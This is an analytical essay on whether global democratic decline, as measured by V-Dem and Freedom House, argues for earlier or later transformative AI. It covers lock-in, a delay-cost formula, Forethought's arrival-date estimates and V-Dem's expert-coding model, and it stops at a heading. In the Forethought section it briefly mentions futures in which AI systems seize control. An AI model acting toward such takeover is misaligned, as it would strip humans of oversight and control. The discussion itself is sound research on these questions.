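# Global democratic backsliding and the timing of advanced AI

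## Democratic decline and the question it raises about AI

Democracy indices, which rate countries each year on how democratic they are, have reported a global decline for about two decades. One of the most widely used comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden that collects the judgments of several thousand scholars and country experts. V-Dem's annual report, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the world's average level of democracy, weighted by population, was about the same at the end of 2025 as in 1978. Some political scientists dispute the size of the decline, and a few have doubted that it happened at all.

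Some people who think about the very long run believe that advanced AI could lock political arrangements in place for centuries, and that it therefore matters a great deal who governs when it arrives. If they are right and democracies are losing ground, it might be better for advanced AI to arrive while democracies still hold much of the world's power, or it might be better to wait until they recover.

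The answer depends partly on what has declined. "Democracy" covers several things, and scholars have several competing words for losing it.

### Kinds of democracy and kinds of decline

Nord and colleagues treat electoral democracy as the core of every other kind of democracy. It requires free, fair and recurring elections, universal suffrage, parties and candidates who can compete freely, and elected officials who actually hold power. It also requires enough freedom of speech, media and association to make the contest reasonably level. Liberal democracy also limits the winner's power through a legislature and courts that check the executive, the rule of law, and equal civil liberties. If a country loses these limits but keeps its elections, citizens can still vote a president out, but little restrains the president until the next election. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) combines the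 electoral and liberal aspects in one score from 0 to 1, and the comparison with 1978 uses that index.

Autocracies can also be electoral or closed. In an electoral autocracy, several parties compete in elections, but under conditions too unfair to count as democratic. In a closed autocracy, such as a one-party state or a ruling monarchy, the chief executive faces no multiparty election.

Autocratization is any substantial fall in a country's level of democracy, whatever level it starts from. Democratic backsliding is a narrower term for the gradual weakening of democratic institutions in a democracy, usually by its own elected leaders. "Democratic recession" refers to the claimed worldwide decline of democracy since about 2006. Three cases show how one of these terms can apply where another does not.

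In May 2014 the army seized power in Thailand. The political scientist Larry Diamond, in *Facing Up to the Democratic Recession* (2015), dates Thailand's return to democracy to 2011 and lists the coup as the end of it. The coup was autocratization of the most abrupt sort rather than backsliding, because the army acted in one stroke and from outside elected office. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, defines backsliding more broadly, as the state-led weakening or elimination of the institutions that sustain a democracy, which includes coups. Bermeo also finds that the most blatant methods, including open-ended coups and election-day fraud, have declined since the Cold War, while elected executives have increasingly enlarged their own powers.

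Turkey is an example of that slower method. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and his Justice and Development Party came to power through elections. According to Diamond, the party then extended partisan control over the courts and the bureaucracy, arrested journalists, and threatened businesses with retaliation if they funded the opposition. This is both democratic backsliding and autocratization. No single event marks when Turkey stopped being a democracy. Diamond settles on 2014 but concedes that the date could be several years earlier. He adds that some of the party's changes had made the country more democratic by removing the army as an independent political power.

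Russia continued to autocratize after it stopped being a democracy. Diamond judges that it fell below the minimum for electoral democracy in 2000, while Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, dates this to 2005. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Stemming the democratic recession*, from about 2008, Diamond describes authoritarian states, Vladimir Putin's Russia foremost among them, that took over independent media, crushed the opposition and tried to cut off foreign help for democrats. A dictatorship that becomes harsher in this way is autocratizing but not backsliding, because it is no longer a democracy.

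All three cases lower a world average, so nobody can tell from the average alone which kind of decline occurred. The difference matters for AI because backsliding changes governments that people had counted as democratic, whereas a dictatorship becoming harsher leaves democracies elsewhere as they were.

Researchers can disagree about whether even a single event ended a democracy. In 1989 Omar al-Bashir took power in Sudan by a military coup. In *Democracy's Third Wave* (1991), the political scientist Samuel Huntington counted Sudan among the new democracies that had reverted to authoritarian rule. In *A third wave of autocratization is here* (2019), the V-Dem researchers Lührmann and Lindberg describe the same coup as replacing an electoral autocracy with a closed one, so in their account Sudan was already an autocracy.

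A broader version of this disagreement underlies much of the scepticism about global decline. According to Diamond, *The Myth of Democratic Recession* (Levitsky and Way, 2015), published in the same journal issue as his article, argues that democracy never spread as far as Freedom House believed, and that many apparent democratic failures were authoritarian regimes becoming more authoritarian. If this is right, part of the measured loss comes from an earlier overcount of democracies, though people in those countries may still have lost freedoms.

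Lührmann and Lindberg prefer "autocratization" as the general term and give three reasons for avoiding "backsliding". "Democratic backsliding" cannot describe an autocracy that becomes more dictatorial. "Back" suggests a return to an earlier condition, when a country may be heading for a new form of authoritarian rule. And "sliding" sounds involuntary, although leaders dismantle institutions on purpose. "Backsliding" is still useful for gradual decline inside democracies, where it is most important to distinguish slow erosion from a coup.

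### Waves, a recession and a third reversal

Huntington popularised the idea that democracy advances and retreats across the world in long waves. *Reassessing the Three Waves of Democratization* (Doorenspleet) summarises his definition of a wave of democratization as a group of transitions to democracy, within a specified period, that significantly outnumber transitions in the opposite direction. In a reverse wave, most regime changes are from democracy to authoritarianism. Huntington's 1991 article gives the following chronology.

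| Movement | Dates | Effect on the number of democracies |
|---|---|---|
| First wave | 1820s to 1926 | Some 29 democracies came into being |
| First reverse wave | 1922 to 1942 | Fell to 12 |
| Second wave | From the Allied victory in the Second World War to 1962 | Rose to 36 |
| Second reverse wave | 1960 to 1975 | Fell to 30 |
| Third wave | From 1974 | Roughly doubled by 1990 |

The dates overlap because some countries were still democratizing when others had begun to turn back. In Huntington's dating, the first reversal began when Mussolini came to power in Italy in 1922, four years before the first wave ended. Huntington's third wave began with Portugal's 1974 revolution and spread through southern Europe, Latin America and parts of Asia, then to Eastern Europe as communist rule collapsed there.

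Huntington asked whether a third reverse wave would follow the third wave, and said that social science could not answer reliably. He did list possible causes. Democratic governments might fail for long enough to lose their legitimacy. A great power might turn authoritarian and encourage imitators, or China might grow rich under authoritarian rule and weaken the democracies around it. He also noted that, apart from foreign conquest, past democracies were almost always ended by people in or near power, through either a military coup or an elected executive who concentrated power in his own hands. Voters and popular revolts had ended democracies in one or two cases at most.

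By 2008 Diamond thought the advance had stopped. He wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that "the world has slipped into a democratic recession". *A global recession for democracies?*, from the American policy group NDN, reproduces the opening passage where he made this claim. He cited countries where democracy had been overthrown or gradually stifled, including Russia, Venezuela, Nigeria, Thailand and Bangladesh. In the piece for the Freeman Spogli Institute he added that such breakdowns do not always last, and pointed to Pakistan, which had just held a competitive election under an unelected president.

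Diamond's fuller statement came in 2015, when he called the recession "mild but protracted" and dated it from about 2006. He granted that the same figures allowed a calmer reading. The number of electoral democracies had stopped growing but had not collapsed, and democracy had survived in poor countries such as Malawi and Sierra Leone where the odds were against it. What persuaded him that this was more than a pause was a set of changes that a count of democracies would miss or understate:

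- democracies were breaking down at a faster rate;
- large emerging countries were becoming less stable or less democratic;
- authoritarian states were becoming more authoritarian;
- the established democracies, beginning with the United States, were performing poorly and losing the will to promote democracy abroad.

The abstract of Diamond's *Facing Up to the Democratic Recession* states that the world had not seen "a third reverse wave". Five years later, Diamond (2020) wrote in *Democratic regression in comparative perspective* that the recession had persisted and deepened.

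Lührmann and Lindberg announced the reversal that Diamond had ruled out in 2015. They first used the phrase "third wave of autocratization" in a 2018 working paper, *Keeping the Democratic Façade*, and their 2019 journal article made it well known. They searched V-Dem's data from 1900 to 2017 for episodes in which a country's electoral democracy score fell by at least a tenth of the full scale, whereas Huntington counted only countries that crossed the line between democracy and autocracy. They defined a wave of autocratization as a period in which the number of countries undergoing such episodes rises while the number democratizing falls.

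By that definition, a wave can begin while more countries are still moving towards democracy than away from it, and this one did. Lührmann and Lindberg date its start to 1994, with early cases in Russia, Armenia and Belarus, but countries moving away from democracy came to outnumber those moving towards it only by 2017. Huntington's test, which is based on the direction of most regime changes, would have given a later date, if any. Much of the disagreement over whether this is a "recession" without a reverse wave or a "third wave" therefore comes from the definitions. V-Dem's own researchers have not settled on 1994 either. Nord and colleagues, including Lindberg, now date the start to 2000.

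Lührmann and Lindberg's 2019 article was less alarming than its title. They found that the new wave mainly affected democracies, which was unusual, and that the leaders behind it had typically taken office legally and kept the outward forms of democracy. They also found that the declines were milder than those of earlier waves and that the share of democratic countries was close to its all-time high. They concluded from data ending in 2017 that "panic is not warranted".

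Lührmann and Lindberg use "democratic recession" to mean autocratization within a single democracy, while Diamond uses it in the more common sense of a decline in democracy across the world.

Tomini (2021) argues that the concept of a wave has little analytical or explanatory power, and that autocratization deserves study whether or not there is a third wave of it. His objection matters for any argument about the future. The term "wave" suggests that countries are moving together and that the movement will continue and then reverse, but a count of countries that changed in the same years cannot establish either. Predicting what governments will look like in ten or thirty years requires evidence about why they are changing.

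### Transformative AI, delay and lock-in

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition does not specify how the technology works, whether it resembles a human mind, or whether the change comes from one system or many. But it sets a high threshold, because industrialisation moved much of the workforce out of farming, multiplied incomes and altered the balance of military power between states.

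Delay means postponing transformative AI past the date when it would otherwise arrive. A law that moves arrival from one year to the next delays it by one year, even if both dates are soon. A delay may last months or decades, and it may result from a government's actions, a treaty or decisions by the companies that build AI. Delay differs from prevention because the technology still arrives eventually, so people who argue for delay have to address what the world will be like when it does.

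Lock-in is a state in which particular values or power-holders become fixed for a very long time. Ordinary dictatorships, even brutal and durable ones, fall short of this because dictators die, their armies desert them, and foreign enemies defeat them. Niger, which is on Diamond's list, lost its democracy in 2009 and regained it in 2011, and a new wave of democratization followed each of Huntington's two reverse waves. The fear is that AI could keep dictatorships from ending in these ways, by giving rulers means of control that do not depend on the loyalty of soldiers, officials or workers. In 1991, Huntington mentioned a technocratic "electronic dictatorship" as one form that authoritarian rule might take in future.

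The timing of advanced AI matters because AI might permanently lock in the political conditions under which it arrives. If bad political periods always ended, later generations could repair the harm of AI arriving during one.

### The question about timing

Does the worldwide trend in democracy give a reason to want transformative AI earlier, a reason to want it later, or neither?

Democratic decline is one of many considerations in judging when advanced AI should arrive. A person may want AI sooner for medical progress, or later because engineers do not yet know how to make it safe, without considering the state of democracy. The question here is what democratic decline adds to such reasons.

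The answer also depends on how political conditions change over time, which is easy to confuse with how they are now. A low level of democracy that stayed the same for fifty years would be bad, but it would give no reason to prefer that advanced AI arrive at one point in those years rather than another. The trend favours an earlier date only if political conditions would be worse later, in the places and respects that matter for AI. It favours a later date if they would be better by the time a delay ended. It favours neither if the decline is too small or uncertain to guide a choice, if it falls mostly on countries with no influence over AI, or if the outcome depends little on which governments are in power.

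Simple projections from Huntington's figures can be badly wrong. In 1942, after two decades of losses had left only 12 democracies, an observer might have wanted any world-changing technology immediately, before the rest fell. Twenty years later there were 36. An observer in the early 1920s, after a century of gains, might as reasonably have advised waiting for still better conditions, but conditions worsened as fascism spread.

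## The argument that democratic decline favours earlier AI

The leading AI companies are based in democracies, so people who fear lock-in may have a reason to want transformative AI before those democracies weaken. Few authors have set this reasoning out in full, so the five premises below are a reconstruction that includes steps people tend to leave unsaid.

1. Democracy is declining.
2. The decline will continue through a delay.
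3. The decline makes the values or power-holders that would guide AI worse.
4. The decline reaches the states and firms that will control AI.
5. AI will fix the conditions it finds.

If all five are true, democratic decline is a reason to want AI earlier. Each has a weaker version that would still support part of the argument.

### What each premise requires

The argument for haste uses past democratic decline mainly as evidence about the future. It would still hold if democracy had been steady for twenty years but was about to collapse, and it would fail if a twenty-year decline was about to level off. So the past decline has to be real, rather than a result of experts rating more strictly, and it has to be of a kind that tends to continue. Diamond's milder finding that democracies were breaking down at a faster rate would give the argument some support even if the world average had barely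 moved, because fragile democracies are more likely to fail during a delay.

The argument depends on how democracy changes between the date transformative AI would otherwise arrive and the date to which it is delayed. If a treaty postpones it from 2032 to 2037, only the change between those years counts, because any earlier loss would happen with or without the treaty. This makes the premise harder to support than it first appears, since a forecaster has to predict what will happen in a period that may not begin for years. However, the decline need not be steady or certain. A serious loss in those years only has to be more likely than a recovery of the same size. The length of the delay also matters. If democracy reached a low point in 2037 and recovered by 2045, a delay to 2037 would be more damaging than a delay to 2045.

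Democratic decline could worsen how AI is guided in two ways. A president whom courts, legislators and voters can no longer restrain is freer to turn AI to his own ends. Citizens and officials may also become less tolerant or less willing to share power. Either change can happen without the other, since a population may keep its liberal values under a ruler who ignores them, and voters may choose an illiberal leader in a fair election. The weaker version of the argument holds even if voters and leaders in democracies don't have especially good values, as long as democracies are less likely than other regimes to give one person all the power and are better at removing people who govern badly.

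The decline would reach those who will control AI only if the states that lead in the technology backslid themselves. AI companies are not run democratically, so what matters is whether a government that answers to voters can regulate them, and whether courts can stop that government from commandeering them for its own purposes. In a weaker version of the argument, the decline affects countries that do not build the most advanced systems but have some influence over those that do, for example as suppliers, large customers or parties to a treaty.

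Control of AI can also pass to an autocracy without any country becoming less democratic. China, a one-party state, could overtake the United States in AI without political institutions changing in either country. The result might be as bad as backsliding in the leading democracy, but the evidence for it would come from chip production and industrial capacity rather than democracy indices. People who write about the timing of AI mostly have this possibility in mind, so it is easy to mistake their arguments for arguments about democratic decline.

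The premise about fixing conditions requires both that AI make political arrangements last and that those arrangements be the ones in place when it arrives. If AI concentrated power wherever anyone built it, building it in a healthy democracy would offer little protection, and hurrying would gain nothing. The arrangements need not last forever, however. If AI only prolonged existing regimes by several decades, or gave incumbents a modest advantage over their opponents, timing would still matter, though the stakes would be closer to those of an ordinary war or revolution than to those of lock-in.

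### The cost of a delay

A short formula shows how the premises fit together:

**cost of a delay of d years = L × V × [p(t) − p(t + d)]**

Here *t* is the date at which transformative AI would otherwise arrive, and *t + d* is the date at which it arrives after the delay. The other terms are:

- *p*, the probability that those who control AI at a given date answer to a working liberal democracy, meaning that voters, courts or a legislature can restrain and replace them;
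- *L*, the probability that AI fixes the conditions at its arrival;
- *V*, the long-run value at stake, or how much better the future would be if AI fixed liberal-democratic control in place rather than some other kind.

The formula follows from comparing two expected values. Suppose a future locked in by people who answer to nobody is worth *B*, one locked in under liberal democracy is worth *B + V*, and one without lock-in is worth *N*. If AI arrives on time, the expected value of the future is L × [B + V × p(t)] + (1 − L) × N. If it arrives late, *p(t + d)* replaces *p(t)*. Subtracting the late value from the on-time value cancels *B* and *N* and leaves the formula.

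The bracket contains the premises about the trend, its continuation and its reach into the states and firms that control AI. The premise that decline makes AI's guidance worse is in *V*, which would be zero if unaccountable rulers used AI as well as accountable ones. The premise about fixing conditions is *L*. Because the terms multiply, the cost is zero if any term is zero, and several moderate doubts can together shrink it substantially.

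Only the bracket can plausibly change sign. It does so if *p* rises during the delay, because a leading democracy recovers or puts better safeguards around its AI projects, and the delay is then beneficial. A large *V* magnifies the harm of delay if *p* is falling and the benefit if *p* is rising. Somebody who thinks that the whole long-run future is at stake therefore has more reason to work out which way *p* is moving, but no more reason to hurry.

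*p* weights each country by its chance of controlling transformative AI, so most countries would barely affect it. It therefore also differs from a democracy index such as V-Dem's population-weighted score, which gives India great weight because so many people live there.

The formula makes three simplifications that matter later. It uses the same *L* at both dates and for every government, although a dictator may be more likely than an elected leader to use AI to make his rule permanent. It treats *p* as yes-or-no, although accountability comes in degrees. It also leaves out the effects of a delay that are unrelated to democracy.

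### What people have actually argued

The blogger Scott Alexander came closest to forecasting political decline in a 2023 commentary on the debate among people worried about AI over whether to pause its development. He wrote that if humanity never gets AI, he expects the future to be short and grim. He thinks humanity will most likely kill itself with synthetic biology. If it doesn't, he expects some mixture of stagnation, falling fertility, "rising totalitarianism", illiberalism and mob rule to impoverish the world and weaken its institutions. He estimated about a 20% chance that AI would destroy the world, and a more than 50% chance that a world without AI would end up dead or "careening towards Venezuela" within a century.

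Alexander did not conclude that AI should come as soon as possible. He thought the political and social problems would take a few generations to reach crisis level, and that short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer without adding much to the risk of collapse. He found with a forecasting tool that even drastic limits on computing power could delay advanced AI only from 2040 to 2070. This partly reassured him, but he could also imagine regulation delaying a technology for longer than planned. The dates come from a 2023 forecast and are now outdated, but his approach of comparing the length of a delay with the speed of decline still makes sense.

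His reasoning also differs from the five premises on what AI would do. Alexander expects new technology to "flip the gameboard" before the decline becomes critical, so he sees AI as a possible way out of bad political conditions. In the reconstructed argument, AI preserves whatever political conditions exist when it arrives. The two views can therefore lead to different conclusions about a world that has already declined a long way. AI would still be welcome there, and perhaps more urgent than ever, if it offered a rescue, but that world would be the worst one in which to build it if AI locks in existing conditions.

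The evidence for the forecast itself was thin. A reader who followed the links Alexander gave as evidence replied that none of them showed totalitarianism to be likely or rising. One was about how certain definitions of "democratic" could be totalitarian in principle, which is not evidence of what governments are doing.

*Are short timelines actually bad?*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong from before the release of GPT-4, argues that if the boom in language models had come ten years later, China "might be a bigger player". The post sees this as a drawback because coordination between countries is much harder than coordination within one, so it would be better to have some years of experience with powerful systems before the United States has to reach an agreement with China. The post also mentions keeping "the good guys in the lead", but by this it means companies that respect safety,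 and it does not discuss democratic decline.

Although it made this case for an early start, the post favoured slowing AI progress at the time of writing. It was undecided about a complete stop of five years, and leaned against going back to prevent the founding of OpenAI and DeepMind. A reply in the discussion added that the point about China seems important if AI would otherwise be thirty years away, but much less so if it would be ten. This reply concerns how fast *p* changes. The balance between great powers takes a long time to shift, so a short delay does little harm.

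### Forethought's estimates for early and late arrival

The most detailed treatment is *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies how to navigate the transition to advanced AI. The note is about a slightly different question, which arrival dates people should have in mind when they decide how to spend money and effort. But to answer it, two contributors had to estimate how good the future would be if AI arrived early or late. The note names them only as Mia and Will, and Will is presumably the philosopher William MacAskill, who works at Forethought.

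Mia and Will considered three dates by which AI might do all of the research needed to improve AI: the end of 2027, of 2035 and of 2045. They set aside futures in which AI systems themselves seize control, estimated the chance of clearing each of four successive hurdles, and multiplied the results. Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than twenty people control nearly all the world's resources. "Good-enough values" are those that would lead to a near-best future if people reflected on them well. The last hurdle is avoiding failures in that reflection, such as settling on values too early, and failures to strike bargains between people with different values. The table gives Mia's figure first and Will's second.

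| Probability of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Empowering good-enough values | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Resulting value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

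Both contributors rate 2035 highest. Compared with 2027, Mia puts the value of the future about 29% higher and Will about 54% higher. By 2045 it has fallen back to the 2027 level or below. (Mia's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16 rather than 0.14, which does not alter the order.)

Forethought names the growing influence of authoritarian governments such as China's as the main reason for the later fall. Mia assumes that China's chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower every rival, rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2045, and that such a lead would produce extreme concentration of power about half the time. The risk from China therefore rises from 5 to 25 percentage points. For the United States, she assumes that the chance of a decisive advantage falls from 85% to 35%, and that the risk of a coup if the United States is dominant falls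 from 22% to 7%. The American share of the risk therefore drops from about 19 points to between 2 and 3.

In these estimates, the risk of a coup in the leading democracy is lower if AI arrives later, largely because slower AI progress and better preparation would make a coup harder. Mia also thinks liberal democracy is more likely to be healthy if AI arrives around 2035. A reader who expects American institutions to keep weakening would have to raise the coup risk at the later dates, and the increase would not need to be enormous to remove 2035's advantage over 2027 in that row of the table. The contributors did not build such a trend into their figures. Their argument against very late arrival is that control of AI changes hands, which would hold even if democracy indices had stayed flat since 2006.

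The note also gives a reason to doubt that an open society is always the better place for AI to arrive. Will, crediting Mia, suggests that once AI can produce extremely persuasive falsehoods, a state that tightly controls information might protect its people from them better than a free society could. He gives this some weight but still thinks open societies are more likely to let the best ideas win over time.

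The table compares worlds in which AI arrives early with worlds in which it arrives late. Those worlds differ in more than the date, so the table does not show the effect of delaying AI. If AI arrives in 2035 because the research is difficult, progress is also likely to be slower once machines take over the research, and institutions get more warning. A law that delayed AI until 2035 would give institutions years to prepare, but it would not necessarily slow the later progress, so it might not bring all of the benefit shown in the table.

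Forethought itself puts little weight on the numbers. The contributors call several of them "illegible guesses" and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have given early arrival the highest value. They first expected later arrival to be better, because a world in which AI comes quickly seemed so chaotic, but became unsure after considering China. They also think AI systems are probably less likely to seize control if AI comes later, and the table excludes that risk by design.

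### When the delay itself changes who is in control

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, made a related argument in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, when he explained why he had not signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models. He thought a pause would be far more useful later, when AI was close to automating its own improvement and a few extra months could decide whether engineers had time to make it safe. He also thought a pause by one country would shift influence to countries that did not take part, particularly if it covered the training of large models but not the building of chip factories and data centres.

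Shulman's reasoning depends on who takes part in the delay, not on whether democracy is declining. He said he might think differently about a binding agreement backed by all the great powers. His preferred outcome was an international deal to regulate the pace of progress at the most dangerous stage. The next best was a race between large international blocs in which the leader was far enough ahead to slow down, partly to guard against a coup against its own system of government. On this view, a democracy's lead is useful because it gives the democracy time to wait, so the view offers little support for using the lead to finish sooner.

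Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues for moving fairly quickly, but on medical grounds. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might cure disease and ageing, and people die while the world waits for it. Bostrom weighs those deaths against the progress in safety that waiting allows, and in his models the best delay is usually a few years at most. Political decline could be added to such a model as another danger that grows during the wait. Bostrom does not include it as a trend, and he considers only the interests of people alive today, which leaves out most of what *V* is meant to measure.

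He does list ways in which a pause could make politics worse. It might cause a recession that leads people to see the world as a fight over limited resources, "increasing conflict and tribalism". An exemption for national security might push AI work into the military, where democratic oversight is weaker and the risk of a coup greater. The AI researcher Nora Belrose argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that the institutions needed to enforce a global pause would themselves raise the risk of permanent tyranny. If any of these effects is large, *p(t + d)* depends on how the delay comes about as well as its length, and a delay could do harm even if democracy would otherwise have held steady.

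## How V-Dem and Freedom House score countries

Most of the evidence that democracy is declining comes from expert judgment. V-Dem and Freedom House turn such judgments into yearly scores. V-Dem's experts work separately, and a statistical model combines their answers. Freedom House's analysts propose scores and defend them in meetings.

### What V-Dem asks its experts

V-Dem builds its scores from answers to questions narrower than how democratic a country is overall. Research assistants can look up some of the answers, such as the share of adults who have the right to vote, and these become observable indicators. Other questions need a specialist's judgment, and their answers become expert-coded indicators.

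*The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues 2026) uses a question about political killings as its example. Experts rate how free a country's people were from such killings in a given year. A 0 means that the state killed opponents systematically, usually with its leaders' approval. A 2 means occasional killings, a 3 means a few isolated cases, and a 4 means none. Governments that kill their opponents often hide it, so experts work from incomplete evidence. Experts may also disagree about where "occasional" ends and "a few isolated cases" begins.

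V-Dem tries to find at least five experts for each question in each country (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026, *Methodology*). At least three of the five should be nationals or permanent residents. Most are academics, and V-Dem turns away people with close ties to political parties or senior officials. It keeps the experts' names secret, partly because some governments might punish them and because governments have an incentive to influence the ratings. The experts also record how confident they are in each rating.

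### How the model combines strict and lenient experts

V-Dem's model estimates how careful and how harsh each expert is, differences that an average of the five ratings would ignore. V-Dem assumes that the subject of each question, such as political killings, has a true level on a continuous scale, which each expert perceives with some error. The expert then picks the category that contains the perceived level, but experts can differ in where they place the borders between categories.

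The probability that an expert gives a rating of *k* is:

**Pr(rating = k) = F[(upper border of k − z) / σ] − F[(lower border of k − z) / σ]**

Here *z* is the true level, *σ* is the typical size of the expert's errors, and *F* is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a random error falls below a given value. The model uses all the answers to a question to jointly estimate *z* for every country and period, and *σ* and the borders for every expert. Experts with a small *σ* have more influence on the result.

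To see what the borders do, suppose that a country's true level is 0.8 and that two experts, Anna and Ben, both perceive it correctly, but Anna is stricter.

| Rating | Levels it covers for Anna | Levels it covers for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.2 to 1.0 | −0.8 to 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.0 to 2.2 | 0.4 to 1.6 |

Suppose one expert, Anna, gives a country a 2 and another, Ben, gives it a 3, so the simple average is 2.5. If an expert as lenient as Ben replaces Anna, the average rises to 3 even though nothing in the country has changed.

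Knowing the borders prevents this mistake. Anna's 2 places the country between −0.2 and 1.0, and Ben's 3 places it between 0.4 and 1.6. Both ratings fit a level between 0.4 and 1.0, so a reasonable estimate is 0.7. After Anna leaves, the two lenient ratings fit anything from 0.4 to 1.6. The estimate is now less precise, but it isn't good evidence that the country improved. The real model uses probabilities rather than hard limits because experts make mistakes.

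To estimate the borders, V-Dem needs experts to rate the same cases. Experts on one country are fairly easy to compare because they usually rate the same years, but comparing an expert on Peru with an expert on Poland is harder. About 12% of the experts, whom V-Dem calls bridge coders, therefore also rate a second country over many years. Others have rated several countries for a single year.

V-Dem also asks experts to rate vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary countries. Rating them requires no special knowledge, and every expert who rates a vignette has the same information. If Anna repeatedly gives a 2 where Ben gives a 3, the difference must come mainly from their standards.

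These links between countries are still sparse. Pemstein and colleagues say they lack enough data to correct fully for different standards across countries. Where links are missing, the model relies more on the experts' average ratings and on the assumption that experts' standards do not differ enormously. Comparisons between countries are therefore less reliable than comparisons of one country with itself a few years earlier, as long as its experts' standards have stayed the same.

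### When all the experts become stricter

Suppose Anna and Ben both grow gloomier and raise every border by 0.5, while the country stays at 0.8. Anna still gives it a 2. Ben's 3 now begins at 0.9, so he lowers his rating to 2. The model keeps each expert's borders fixed across all years, so it still treats Ben's 2 as ending at 0.4. Only levels between −0.2 and 0.4 now fit both ratings. The estimate drops from about 0.7 to about 0.1, although only the experts' standards have changed.

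Coder drift is a change over time in how strictly experts rate the same conditions. V-Dem's model handles it much better when only one expert drifts. That expert's ratings diverge from the others', so the model treats the expert as less reliable and gives their ratings less weight. If all the experts drift together, the model can't detect the drift because their ratings still agree.

In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues concede that the model probably could not adjust if all of a country's experts became stricter over the same years. The concession is more credible because several of them lead V-Dem. They doubt that such drift has had much effect, partly because experts answer specific questions with defined categories rather than rating "democracy". Vignettes would reveal drift only if the same experts rated them again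 over the years and the model allowed the experts' borders between categories to move.

V-Dem can correct for a difference in standards shared by a group of experts if another group without that difference has rated the same years. Experts who rate the nineteenth century tend to be more generous than those who rate later periods. Both groups rated the years from 1900 to 1920, so V-Dem estimated the gap and adjusted for it. No second group with unchanged standards exists for the past decade. Since 2020, V-Dem has asked new experts to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 as well as recent years, hoping that considering a longer period will make their standards more consistent.

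### From answers to the Liberal Democracy Index

V-Dem combines the estimate for political killings with others, such as those for torture and access to justice, into an index of equality before the law and individual liberty. To score the liberal component of democracy, it averages this index with two others that measure how far courts and the legislature constrain the executive.

The Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) has five parts: elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association, suffrage, and freedom of expression. Half of the index is a weighted average of the five, and the other half is their product. If any part is zero, the product is zero. This reflects the idea that a universal right to vote is worth little when the opposition cannot stand. The averaged half still gives credit for the freedoms that remain. Coppedge and colleagues illustrate this by comparing Switzerland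 before 1971, where women could not vote in national elections but people could organise and read independent newspapers, with Mussolini's Italy, where people could not organise or read independent newspapers.

The LDI combines the electoral index, *E*, with the liberal component, *C*:

**LDI = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × C + 0.5 × E^1.585 × C**

V-Dem chose the exponent so that a country with an *E* of 0.5 and a perfect *C* scores exactly 0.5. A country with an *E* of 0.8 and a *C* of 0.9 has an LDI of about 0.72. If its president then sidelines the courts and the legislature, so that *C* falls to 0.6, the LDI falls to about 0.54 even though *E* has not changed. The same fall in *C* would lower the LDI of a country with an *E* of 0.3 by only about 0.10, because the formula gives checks on power less weight where elections are poor.

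Coppedge and colleagues tried several other defensible formulas for the electoral index, and the results correlated with the official version at 0.94 or higher. The alternatives differed mainly in their average values. The choice of formula therefore matters little for ranking countries, but it could affect how many countries score above a fixed threshold.

V-Dem estimates the uncertainty in a score by recalculating it with many plausible values for each indicator. The published interval has a 68% probability of containing the true value if the model's assumptions are correct. It is wider when few experts have answered or when they disagree. Coder drift does not necessarily widen it, because experts whose standards shift together may still agree.

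Two technical choices affect how well the data capture change. If no expert changes a rating for decades, as often happens for northern European countries, V-Dem counts the whole period as one observation rather than dozens, so that its estimates don't appear more certain than they should. V-Dem also tried assuming that each year would resemble the year before, but this blurred sudden changes. For example, Germany's good post-war record raised its estimated score on political killings during the Holocaust, so V-Dem dropped the assumption.

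### Regime types and rules for counting change

V-Dem's data also sort countries into the four regime types, from closed autocracy to liberal democracy. An electoral democracy must have an EDI above 0.5 and free and fair elections. A liberal democracy must also score above 0.8 on the liberal component and pass further tests on access to justice and the transparent enforcement of laws. V-Dem's steering committee endorses the main indices but not this classification, which belongs to the researchers who designed it.

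A very small change in score can move a country from one regime type to another, so Nord and colleagues place countries in a "grey zone" if their uncertainty intervals cross the boundary between types. In 2025, Kenya and Nigeria were on the democratic side of the grey zone, and Indonesia and Mexico were on the autocratic side.

To measure changes over ten years, Nord and colleagues compare separate aspects of democracy, such as freedom of expression. They count an aspect as substantially worse in a country if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, has fallen by at least 0.05 and the intervals for the two years do not overlap. For most single questions, which are scored from 0 to 4, the fall must be at least 0.5.

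Because the published intervals cover only 68%, the overlap test is less strict than the usual 95% standard. If the errors in the two years were independent and equally large, two intervals that just failed to overlap would correspond to about 84% confidence that the scores differ. The minimum fall of 0.05 makes the rule stricter for precisely measured countries.

V-Dem uses a different rule to count "autocratizing" countries. A country qualifies when annual falls of more than 0.01 in its EDI add up to more than 0.1. The country in the earlier calculation would not qualify, because its EDI did not change even though its LDI fell by 0.18 when its president sidelined the courts and the legislature. Counts for recent years can rise later, because V-Dem adds a country only once its losses are large enough, then dates the episode from the year they began.

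V-Dem recalculates the whole dataset every year, using new experts and improved data, so a country's score for 2015 may differ between the 2016 and 2026 editions. Measurements of a trend should take all years from one edition, because combining figures from successive reports would mix changes in countries with changes in the data.

### How Freedom House reaches a score

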